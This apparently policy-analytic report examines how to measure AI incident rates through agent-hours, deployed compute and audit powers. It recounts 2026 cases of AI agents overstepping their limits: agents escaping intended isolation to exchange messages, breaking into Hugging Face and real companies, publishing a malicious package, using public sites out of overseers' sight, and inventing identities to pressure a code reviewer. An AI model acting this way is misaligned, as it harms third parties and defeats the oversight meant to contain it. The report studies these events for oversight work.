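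One Anthropic experiment shows how hard it can be to convert agent-hours to human hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents spent a combined 800 hours on an AI safety research problem and recovered 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. If each researcher worked 40 hours, they spent 80 hours in total, one-tenth of the agents' time. But they recovered much less of the gap, so matching the agents would have taken them more than 80 hours, and the experiment doesn't show how much more.

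### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 can be used to test these measures. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test of hacking ability. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack. According to an OpenAI technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and made its role public on 21 July.

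That disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The tests took place in or through an outside partner's environment. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

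- Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. This happened in four separate runs.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. It then used credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, to get further into that company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

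The earliest of these runs dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed anything.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar incident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed on 28 July that data was leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. An agent had tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and had invented several identities to pressure the person reviewing the code. The reviewer rejected it, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

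Customer use would be the wrong denominator for all of these events, whatever their legal status. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the July attack to a research model that only OpenAI used. That model therefore had zero customer agent-hours. Dividing by the number of ChatGPT users would be no better, because OpenAI's incident rate would fall whenever ChatGPT gained users, even if OpenAI's tests became no safer.

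A full denominator for Mythos 5 would have to include the hours run by outside testers as well as internal use. AISI's agents ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the government institute set the task and chose the permissions. Anthropic could probably count the requests its models received from AISI, but it might not know what access the agents had.

The risk to customers may be much lower than these cases suggest, though this is based on the companies' own assessments. OpenAI says the agents in the July test lacked the safeguards and review systems that its products have, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour it found.

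### Agents that get stuck

Using a rate per agent-hour assumes that every hour is equally risky. If incidents occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, an agent that runs for *t* hours has a probability of 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of causing at least one. Ten agents that run for one hour each then carry the same risk as one agent that runs for ten hours.

The incidents of 2026 cast doubt on that assumption, because many of the agents involved had been unable to finish their tasks. METR found that the OpenAI agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, Claude turned to the internet after failing to reach the fictional target. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed, although AISI notes that agents in other runs misbehaved even when they had the instructions they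 needed.

If agents become more likely to break rules the longer they fail, agent-hours understate the risk of long runs. Suppose the risk per hour rises in proportion to the time an agent has been running, reaching *at* after *t* hours. The accumulated risk is then *at*²/2. One ten-hour run has a risk of 50*a*, ten times the 5*a* for ten one-hour runs, although both total ten agent-hours.

Developers could check this in their own records by noting how long each agent had been running when it first went beyond its instructions. If most cases came late, publishing separate rates for short and long runs would make sense. The number of impossible tasks might predict incidents better than either, but developers usually discover only afterwards that a task was impossible.

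### One incident or 700

The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, and the other cases leave a similar choice.

| Case | Events | Agents or runs | Other possible counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 1 | About 700 agents | About 1,200 agents exchanging messages |
| Anthropic's tests | 3 | 6 runs | 15 systems that ran the malicious package |
| AISI's test | 1 | 10 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions |

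Counting agents makes the incident rate look more precise than it is. If 700 agents had misbehaved independently, the long-run average for the same amount of activity would probably be between about 650 and 750. If they were all part of a single event, the range would be about 0.03 to 5.6 events, so the true rate could be many times lower or several times higher than the observed one.

The agents did not act independently. They shared tools and information, and one of them coordinated much of the work. METR reviewed a random sample of 30 agents' records and found that nine of those agents had received assignments that originated with the coordinator. Most of the 700 agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face if they had been unable to communicate. It is better to count this as one incident, like a single fault that affects many customers, and report the number of agents separately,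 much as aviation authorities do with deaths.

Communication between agents also weakens the link between incidents and agent-hours. Twelve agents can form 66 pairs, while 1,200 can form about 720,000. If one agent's discovery can spread to all the others, an hour of 1,200 agents running together may be much more dangerous than an hour of 1,200 agents running in isolation. A developer that runs large groups of agents on shared systems could then have more incidents per agent-hour than a competitor that runs the same models in smaller groups.

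It is also hard to say when the incident began. OpenAI traces the agents' misuse of a shared software store to May, when they started leaving each other messages there during training. By 26 May, some had used the store to reach the internet. In late June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, and agents set up a new message board on 8 July. An analyst could count these as four incidents or as stages of one. There is a good case for grouping them, because the research model behind most of the July attack had been in training while the earlier message board existed.

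The same chronology shows that a developer can detect an incident without recognising it. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and OpenAI's responders connected it to the agents' activity, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI also acknowledges that its incident response leaders did not see how significant the agents' communication was. The reporting probability therefore depends on both the quality of the monitoring and whether staff understand what they have detected.

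### Ten runs out of 122

Unusually, AISI published the number of runs as well as the number of incidents. It ran its test 122 times with seven models, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of those runs. Those ten runs are 8.2% of the total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent.

The breakdown by model invites a comparison between developers:

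| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to misbehave, the probability of a gap at least this large between them would be about 0.02 (Fisher's exact test). But the test assumes independent runs, and these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI stresses that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The evidence that Mythos 5 is the riskier model is therefore weaker than it appears from the table. The misconfigured prompts could also have affected one model's runs more than the other's.

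The 8.2% is not a valid estimate for ordinary use. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests. The task was to break into a simulated network, and nobody told the agents to keep away from real people. Most customers ask for something different, and the filters are on. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

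The rate is also high partly because the denominator covers only this test, which AISI investigated because something had gone wrong in it. If AISI had run nine other tests of the same size without a problem, the rate across all ten would be 0.8%. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed, which could raise or lower that broader figure.

Anthropic's review shows how much the choice matters. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times higher. This difference is weak evidence of which organisation runs safer tests, because Anthropic reviewed every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, while AISI examined one test in which every agent had it. Anthropic also counted only successful intrusions into real organisations, whereas AISI included failed attempts. If AISI had used Anthropic's criterion, its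 count might have been close to zero.

Simulations allow fairer comparisons between models because testers can fix the number of runs in advance and give every model the same task without endangering anyone. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This finding compares the models under those conditions but doesn't measure how often they carry out such attacks in ordinary use.

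### Hours with access

Agent-hours would be a better measure if they counted only the time in which an agent could do harm. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access among the causes of agent incidents, so developers could count hours with internet access, or hours with permission to change files and send messages. Suppose two developers each log 1 million agent-hours, but the first gives its agents internet access for 10% of that time and the second for 50%. If only those hours carry risk and the risk per hour is equal, the second can expect five times as many incidents. Dividing incidents by hours with internet access, instead of by all agent-hours, would give both developers the same expected rate.

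A developer could also separate hours by type of work. Anthropic already sorts Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of activity, one of which is operating software, including deploying and configuring it. An agent that deploys software probably has more opportunity to disrupt a live service than one that explains how a program works, so an incident rate for operating sessions alone would be more informative about service disruptions.

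Counting only the hours in which agents were supposed to have internet access has a serious flaw, as the incidents of 2026 show. Some of the year's most serious incidents came from runs in which OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet or Anthropic believed that its test environments had no connection. Those runs would have added no hours to the denominator.

Written permissions can also understate what an agent can do. OpenAI's agents left messages for each other using only their permission to install software packages. A developer that classed agent-hours with that permission as harmless would have missed the channel through which the attack developed.

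A better solution is to total connected and isolated hours separately. For agents that have internet access by design, the rate would be harmful actions per connected hour. For agents that a developer intends to isolate, the rate would be escapes per isolated hour, which measures how well the isolation works. Anthropic's three incidents and the attack on Hugging Face belong with the isolated agents, although Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open and OpenAI's had to exploit a flaw. AISI's case belongs with the connected agents.

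### Thirty thousand agents at once

Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If that number held day and night, it would come to 720,000 agent-hours a day, or about 22 million for the month. At that rate, the platform would take less than two hours to exceed the roughly 50,000 agent-hours that 700 agents would total in three full days.

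Anthropic also screens every action on the platform before the agent carries it out. In August it made more than a billion of these screening decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. Together with the agent-hour figures, this gives about 45 decisions per agent-hour and one blocked action for roughly every 1,000 agent-hours.

This count of blocked actions is probably the closest thing to a published incident rate for internal agents, but a blocked action is not an incident. Some of the blocked actions will have been harmless ones that looked suspicious. The count also leaves out harmful actions that the screening missed, which are the ones most likely to become incidents. As with account bans, a higher number may only reflect stricter screening.

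The conversion to agent-hours is uncertain too. Anthropic's figure may include agents that were waiting for a person or for another program. The safety research experiment cost about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours, or $22.50 an hour. At that price, 720,000 agent-hours would cost about $16 million a day, or nearly $6 billion a year. That seems high for internal research alone, and suggests that the average agent did much less computing per hour than the agents in the experiment, or that fewer agents ran at night.

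These hours are probably also the wrong denominator for Anthropic's own incidents. The tests in which Claude broke into real organisations ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from the company's sensitive internal systems, while the 30,000 agents ran on its main platform. Most of the 22 million agent-hours a month probably had nothing to do with hacking tests, so dividing the three incidents by them would make the rate look misleadingly small. For a better denominator, Anthropic would need to publish the running time of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, and ideally of the smaller number that had a working internet connection.

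### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can see almost none of this activity, and even investigators invited by a developer may be unable to publish details of it. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the July attack. They received about 1,300 records of individual runs and copies of more than 70,000 messages and files. METR describes each record as extremely long, but notes that OpenAI removed some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property. METR gives the number of agents launched only as "tens of thousands". If that means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the agents launched. The share could be less than 1%, and no total of agent-hours is available to use instead.

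Outsiders sometimes find traces that agents leave on public websites. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). According to Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026), OpenAI had kept quiet about the episode for weeks and acknowledged after the researchers' report that it had not disclosed it.

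The discovery depended on the agents choosing a public site that kept old versions of its pages. If they had used a private server, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI would have known. The researchers could count the posts but could not tell from them how many other agents were running at the time without leaving a trace.

Later that month, OpenAI said that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released six. More such reports would improve the numerator of an incident rate, but OpenAI would also have to publish the denominator, which is the number of runs or agent-hours it searched to find the incidents.

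Some researchers have tried to build a denominator from what users post. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, that found 698 incidents of scheming in more than 180,000 transcripts shared on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. That is about 0.4% of the transcripts, but people are more likely to post conversations that show alarming AI behavior, so the rate in ordinary use could be far lower. The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the six months, though more people using agents, or more interest in posting about them, could account for much of that increase.

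Developers could calculate agent-hours from records that many of them probably already keep. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies retain logs of agents' activity and information about their tools, and make these available to investigators on request. They say voluntary incident databases usually lack such material because it can be sensitive. To provide a denominator for incident rates, a developer could publish only total running time, broken down by model, level of access and whether safeguards were on. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish much the same facts about each incident, including which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. An analyst with both the running times and the incident facts could match each incident to the hours in which it could have happened.

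## Deployed compute

Deployed compute is the hardware that runs a developer's models. Without the developer's help, outsiders can estimate it better than any of the other measures, because satellites can photograph the power lines and cooling equipment that large data centres need. But most estimates also include training hardware, and they give little idea of what the models are doing.

### Chips, operations and megawatts

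A simple count of chips treats old and new ones alike. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) converts chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, about 2 × 10^15, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

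IT power, measured in megawatts, is the electricity a site can supply to its computing hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes about 1,450 watts for each H100, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but performs 2.5 times as many operations as an H100. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents with the older chip and 1,210 with the newer one. A developer that replaced its H100s with GB200s could gain three-quarters more computing power without using more electricity.

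The choice of unit affects which data centre ranks as the largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, first in November 2026 at about 1,037 MW, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene at about 824 MW. But a report listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page that month ranks Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI data centre by computing capacity. The rankings probably differ because Amazon's Trainium2 chips perform fewer operations per megawatt than Nvidia's latest chips.

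### Fans, permits and chip sales

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres explains how researchers find a site and estimate its size. They start with news reports and company announcements, then look in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They can also consult air-quality permits, which data centres normally need because their diesel generators pollute the air. These permits give the number of generators and their capacity.

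Chips turn their electricity into heat, so the cooling system shows roughly how much power they can draw. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from features such as the number and size of its fans, and then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The water flow given in a permit corresponds to about 212 MW.

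If researchers know which chips a site contains, they can multiply the number of chips by the server power per chip and add 14% for other equipment. This method is more reliable, but developers rarely disclose which chips they use.

Epoch AI judges that its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that means roughly 680 to 1,320 MW, a range that includes the estimates for both New Carlisle and Abilene, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI initially mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

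The data also leave out many sites. In December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Other researchers can check only part of the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells access to its own satellite-based model instead of publishing it.

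Company accounts provide a separate way to estimate how many chips exist. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from Nvidia's revenue from computing products, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2025. It assumes that 95–99% of this came from hardware and uses chip prices to estimate how many Nvidia sold. Sales can be traced to the chips' owners, who are often not the developers using them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use.

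### Five developers compared

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five developers used in December 2025, for training and running models combined:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
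| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's statement that it had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. As a check, Epoch AI converted OpenAI's reported cloud spending into chips and got 1.64 million, which is close to the power-based estimate. For the end of 2024, the same check gave about a third more chips than the power-based estimate.

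The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. Its 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and a competitor's estimate may be biased. Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power capacity but only 42% of its reported cloud spending for 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. If both companies had the same number of incidents, Anthropic's incident rate would be 1.4 times OpenAI's when measured by power and 2.4 times when measured by spending.

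Google DeepMind's compute is hard to estimate mainly because Google has disclosed that its cloud business used about half of its machine-learning compute in 2025, but not how much of either half went to DeepMind. Epoch AI acknowledges "significant guesswork" about DeepMind's share. At the extremes of the intervals for the two developers, DeepMind could have had less than half of OpenAI's compute or twice as much.

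As with weekly users, analysts need an average over the year rather than the latest figure. OpenAI's compute rose from about 386,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million during 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 over the year, so dividing incidents by the December figure would understate the incident rate by nearly half.

### Whose chips, and what they run

It is often unclear who uses a data centre. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names DeepMind as that site's user but marks the entry "speculative". A developer may also rent only part of a building, under a contract that neither side publishes.

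Developers' compute is also hard to compare when cloud companies sell access to their models. Epoch AI counts hardware as Anthropic's when it runs Claude for customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, because Anthropic pays for it. It doesn't count the hardware Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models as OpenAI's, because OpenAI doesn't pay for it. This follows the companies' accounts, but the same kind of use then counts for one developer and not for the other. Epoch AI estimates the effect at around 10–25% of a developer's compute.

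Estimates of a developer's deployed compute can miss almost all use of its open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware. A small developer with a popular open model could therefore have many incidents but very little deployed compute.

The largest gap in the figures for closed models is the split between training and use. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research in 2024. Inference was about 31% of that total, and its share rose to roughly half by 2025. For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI derives $2.7 billion for inference and $4.1 billion for research and training, so inference was about 40%.

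Those shares, applied to OpenAI's year-end capacity, imply that its total compute grew 4.5-fold during 2025, while the compute used to run models for customers grew about sevenfold. If incidents had grown in proportion to customer use, the number of incidents per unit of total compute would have risen by about 60%, even though each use was as safe as before.

The split is also less clear than it appears in the accounts. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results, so training involves running the model a great deal. OpenAI's agents were in training when they began leaving each other messages in a shared software store. A denominator limited to deployed compute would exclude the hardware they ran on.

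### What a megawatt can do

Deployed compute is the hardest of the six measures for a developer to inflate by adding capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so an extra 100 MW would cost nearly $4 billion. But a developer could relabel training chips as deployment chips at no cost, and idle chips count as much as busy ones.

The more serious objection is that incidents don't rise in proportion to compute. Dividing incidents by megawatts, like dividing them by calls or agent-hours, makes an efficient developer look more dangerous. If its software handles twice as many questions on the same hardware, it will have twice as many incidents per megawatt, even though the risk per question is the same.

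Efficiency also changes quickly. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. If agents' activity grew in proportion to that capacity and each task was as risky as before, incidents per unit of compute would have risen by 77%.

The type of work matters even more. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled the output of about 3.4 million Nvidia chips if they all ran Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is plausible for a long programming session, they could produce only 500 million, one-fortieth as many.

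A megawatt used for short search summaries may produce far more text than one used for programming agents, but the agents have far more opportunity to damage a customer's files. For incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority, this difference in opportunity matters most, and adding the megawatts together hides it.

A benchmark from Artificial Analysis could help estimate how many agents a given amount of power can run. It replays records of real programming agents on a computer system and measures how many the system can serve at once per megawatt without becoming too slow. But the result depends on the system and the model. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions if the agents used efficient open models.

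### Stolen weights

Access points are a better measure of exposure to weight theft than compute. They are the sites that hold the weights and the people and systems able to copy them. Theft depends on copies and access rather than use, so adding chips to a building that already has a copy gives a thief little new opportunity.

In the invented example below, each person with access has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or letting someone else steal them.

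| | Concentrated developer | Dispersed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed compute | 1,000 MW | 500 MW |
| Sites with a copy of the weights | 1 | 10 |
| People able to copy them | 200 | 2,000 |
| Expected thefts per year | 0.2 | 2 |
| Expected thefts per year per 1,000 MW | 0.2 | 4 |

The dispersed developer's rate per megawatt is 20 times higher, but its rate per person with access is the same. A developer can also reduce access without giving up any compute, for example by letting its researchers query a model but not download it.

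Some access points are riskier than others, so a simple count is only a start. An engineer at a well-guarded site may need a colleague's approval to copy anything, while someone using a forgotten administrator account at a cloud provider may not. Outsiders can identify some large sites from satellite images, but they can't see which ones hold a particular model or how many people can copy it. The measure isn't useful for open-weight models, because the developer has already released the weights publicly.

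### Internal research

Internal use produces no customer bills or web traffic, so the compute a developer assigns to research may be the only sizeable evidence of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 900,000 H100-equivalents assigned to research and development at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on compute for research and development in the documents for their stock market listings in January 2026.

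Research compute could show that one developer's internal activity is far larger than another's, or that it has grown severalfold. It is too broad for a precise incident rate because it includes training runs in which a model only processes text and has no tools to misuse. Two laboratories could have the same total research compute but very different opportunities for incidents if one used most of it for such runs and the other for agents with internet access.

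### A ceiling on token claims

Compute is most useful as a check on other measures, because a developer cannot process more tokens than its hardware allows. That limit depends on how many parameters a model uses to process each token, called its active parameters. Kimi K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token.

Each active parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so processing a token takes at least 2 × active parameters operations. A group of chips performs chips × operations per second × utilisation, where utilisation is the share of their theoretical maximum that they achieve. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives:

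tokens per second ≤ chips × operations per second × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, with 30% utilisation and a model with 100 billion active parameters.

1. The chips perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 operations per second.
2. Each token takes 2 × 100 billion = 2 × 10^11 operations.
3. The ceiling is 3 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^11) = 150 million tokens per second.
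4. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that comes to about 13 trillion tokens.

If this developer claimed to process 20 trillion tokens a day, its utilisation would have to be higher than 30%, which is possible. A claim of 50 trillion would exceed the 43 trillion that the chips could process at 100% utilisation, so either the claim or one of the other inputs would have to be wrong.

Google's stated total of about 1.2 billion tokens per second passes the test easily. The ceiling would be about 4.7 billion tokens per second, given DeepMind's estimated compute at the end of 2025 and the same assumptions of 30% utilisation and 100 billion active parameters. Google's total would look doubtful only if its models averaged more than about 390 billion active parameters, or if Google ran them on only a small part of that hardware. The test can't confirm the total, because one half as large would also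 pass.

An honest token count can exceed the ceiling if it includes cached input, because the ceiling applies only to tokens that the hardware processes. In the earlier software repair example, 99% of the tokens were repeats, and SemiAnalysis notes in its work on benchmarks that programming agents generally reuse a great deal of text. An analyst therefore has to subtract cached tokens from the claimed count before comparing it with the ceiling.

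### Why models generate less text than the ceiling allows

A model can process a long input in parallel, but it generates its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must load the model's weights from memory, and loading data often takes longer than the calculations. The 1 trillion parameters of Kimi K2.6 take up 500 gigabytes in the compressed format that Epoch AI assumes. A rack of 72 GB200 chips needs nearly a millisecond to load them, even at full speed.

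Developers reduce the loading needed per token by serving hundreds of users at once, so that each time the chips load the weights, they produce a token for every user. But the chips must also load the stored record of each user's earlier text, which grows as the conversation gets longer. This is a large part of why long programming sessions produce so much less output on the same hardware.

Output can fall far below the ceiling. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 benchmark runs and found that chips achieved about 65% of their maximum speed for calculation and 30% for moving data. At 65% utilisation, the formula gives a ceiling of about 7.3 million tokens per second for one rack running Kimi K2.6. For requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI's fuller model gives about 400,000 output tokens per second, or about 5% of the ceiling. Counting input tokens as well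 brings the total to 3.6 million, about half the ceiling.

Outsiders lack most of the inputs to either calculation for a closed model. Developers seldom publish the number of active parameters. If the model in the worked example had 30 billion active parameters instead of 100 billion, the ceiling would be 500 million tokens per second, and with 300 billion it would be 50 million. The ceiling also depends on the number format, because many chips perform 4-bit operations faster than 8-bit ones. Outsiders also don't know how many chips were running models rather than training them, how busy those chips were at night, or how long the typical request was. A regulator with the power to demand compute records could use them to set a much tighter ceiling.

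## Who can check a developer's figures

Compute records would help a regulator only if it had the power to demand them and some way to tell whether they were genuine. Checks on a usage figure offer four levels of assurance:

1. **Unaudited statement.** The developer publishes a number, and nobody outside the company examines it.
2. **Statement with legal penalties.** Nobody examines the number beforehand, but the developer can face a fine or lawsuit if it is false.
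3. **Independent audit.** An outside professional tests the number against the developer's records and reports the result.
4. **Direct access to logs.** A regulator or evaluator works from the records themselves and can recalculate the number.

Most published usage figures, including Google's token totals and ChatGPT's weekly users, are unaudited statements. Anthropic's customer counts reach the second level because they appear in its prospectus, but the auditor's opinion in a prospectus normally covers only the financial statements.

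The table places the main legal powers and voluntary commitments on this scale.

| Power or commitment | Level | Does it reach usage figures? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ban on false statements | Legal penalties | Only if the figure supports a claim about catastrophic risk or the developer's safety framework |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Legal penalties | Probably, if the Commission needs the figure to assess compliance |
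| Digital Services Act (DSA), Article 24(3) | Legal penalties | Yes, for EU user counts |
| DSA, Article 37 | Independent audit | Yes, for the EU user counts of the largest services |
| DSA, Article 72 | Direct access | Yes, where needed to monitor compliance with the DSA |
| White House accord | Independent audit (voluntary) | Not mentioned |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Direct access (voluntary) | Possibly for internal use; customer data are off limits |

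### False statements under SB 53

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* includes the exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances.

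A developer that exaggerated its weekly users would probably break neither rule, because a user count doesn't measure catastrophic risk. That would change if the developer used the figure to support a safety claim. Suppose it announces one loss-of-control incident in 500 million agent-hours and concludes that the risk is small, but its logs record only 50 million. The true rate is ten times higher, so the statement about risk is misleading. The ban could also apply if the developer had promised in its framework to monitor all internal use and falsely claimed to have done so.

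The maximum penalty is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Amendments cut it from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis, and Anthropic earned $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

False reports are also hard to detect. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter federal rules, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General. This criticism is especially strong for usage figures because few employees would know that a published total of agent-hours was 30% too high, though they may well recognise a concealed disaster.

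### What the European Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand a provider's compliance documents and any further information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Because Article 55 contains the incident-reporting duty, the Commission could argue that it needs the volume of use to judge whether a provider tracks incidents adequately. It would have to state that purpose in its request.

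A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. If Anthropic's second-half revenue matched its first-half revenue, 3% of its turnover for the year would be about $980 million, nearly 1,000 times California's maximum penalty.

The Commission sent its first requests in late August. One set asked about safety, security, external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from October, names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. Neither account mentions a question about how much the models are used, although the questions about monitoring come close.

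If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model itself. This is a major change from May, when The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described regulators as dependent on companies volunteering access. The Commission is also building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on providers' statements, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But Article 92 gives access to a model through its API, source code or other technical means, and while testing a model can show how often it misbehaves on a set task, it can't show how many people used it in a given month.

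The Commission has stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. For these systems, Mondaq reports that its AI Office can inspect premises and interview people. Inspectors could ask an engineer how the company calculates a usage total, and the answer is often more revealing than a written definition.

### Audits required by law

An early version of SB 53 would have required audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. According to the California Assembly analysis of that version, the requirement would have started only in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. SB 315 in Illinois provides for annual audits from 2028. An auditor could confirm that a developer follows its safety plan without checking its query counts, so these audits will help verify incident rates only if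 their scope includes usage figures.

Two California bills debated in 2025 concerned who may do this work. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors. A register would make it easier to identify auditors with a record of misconduct, but it would not require a developer to hire an auditor.

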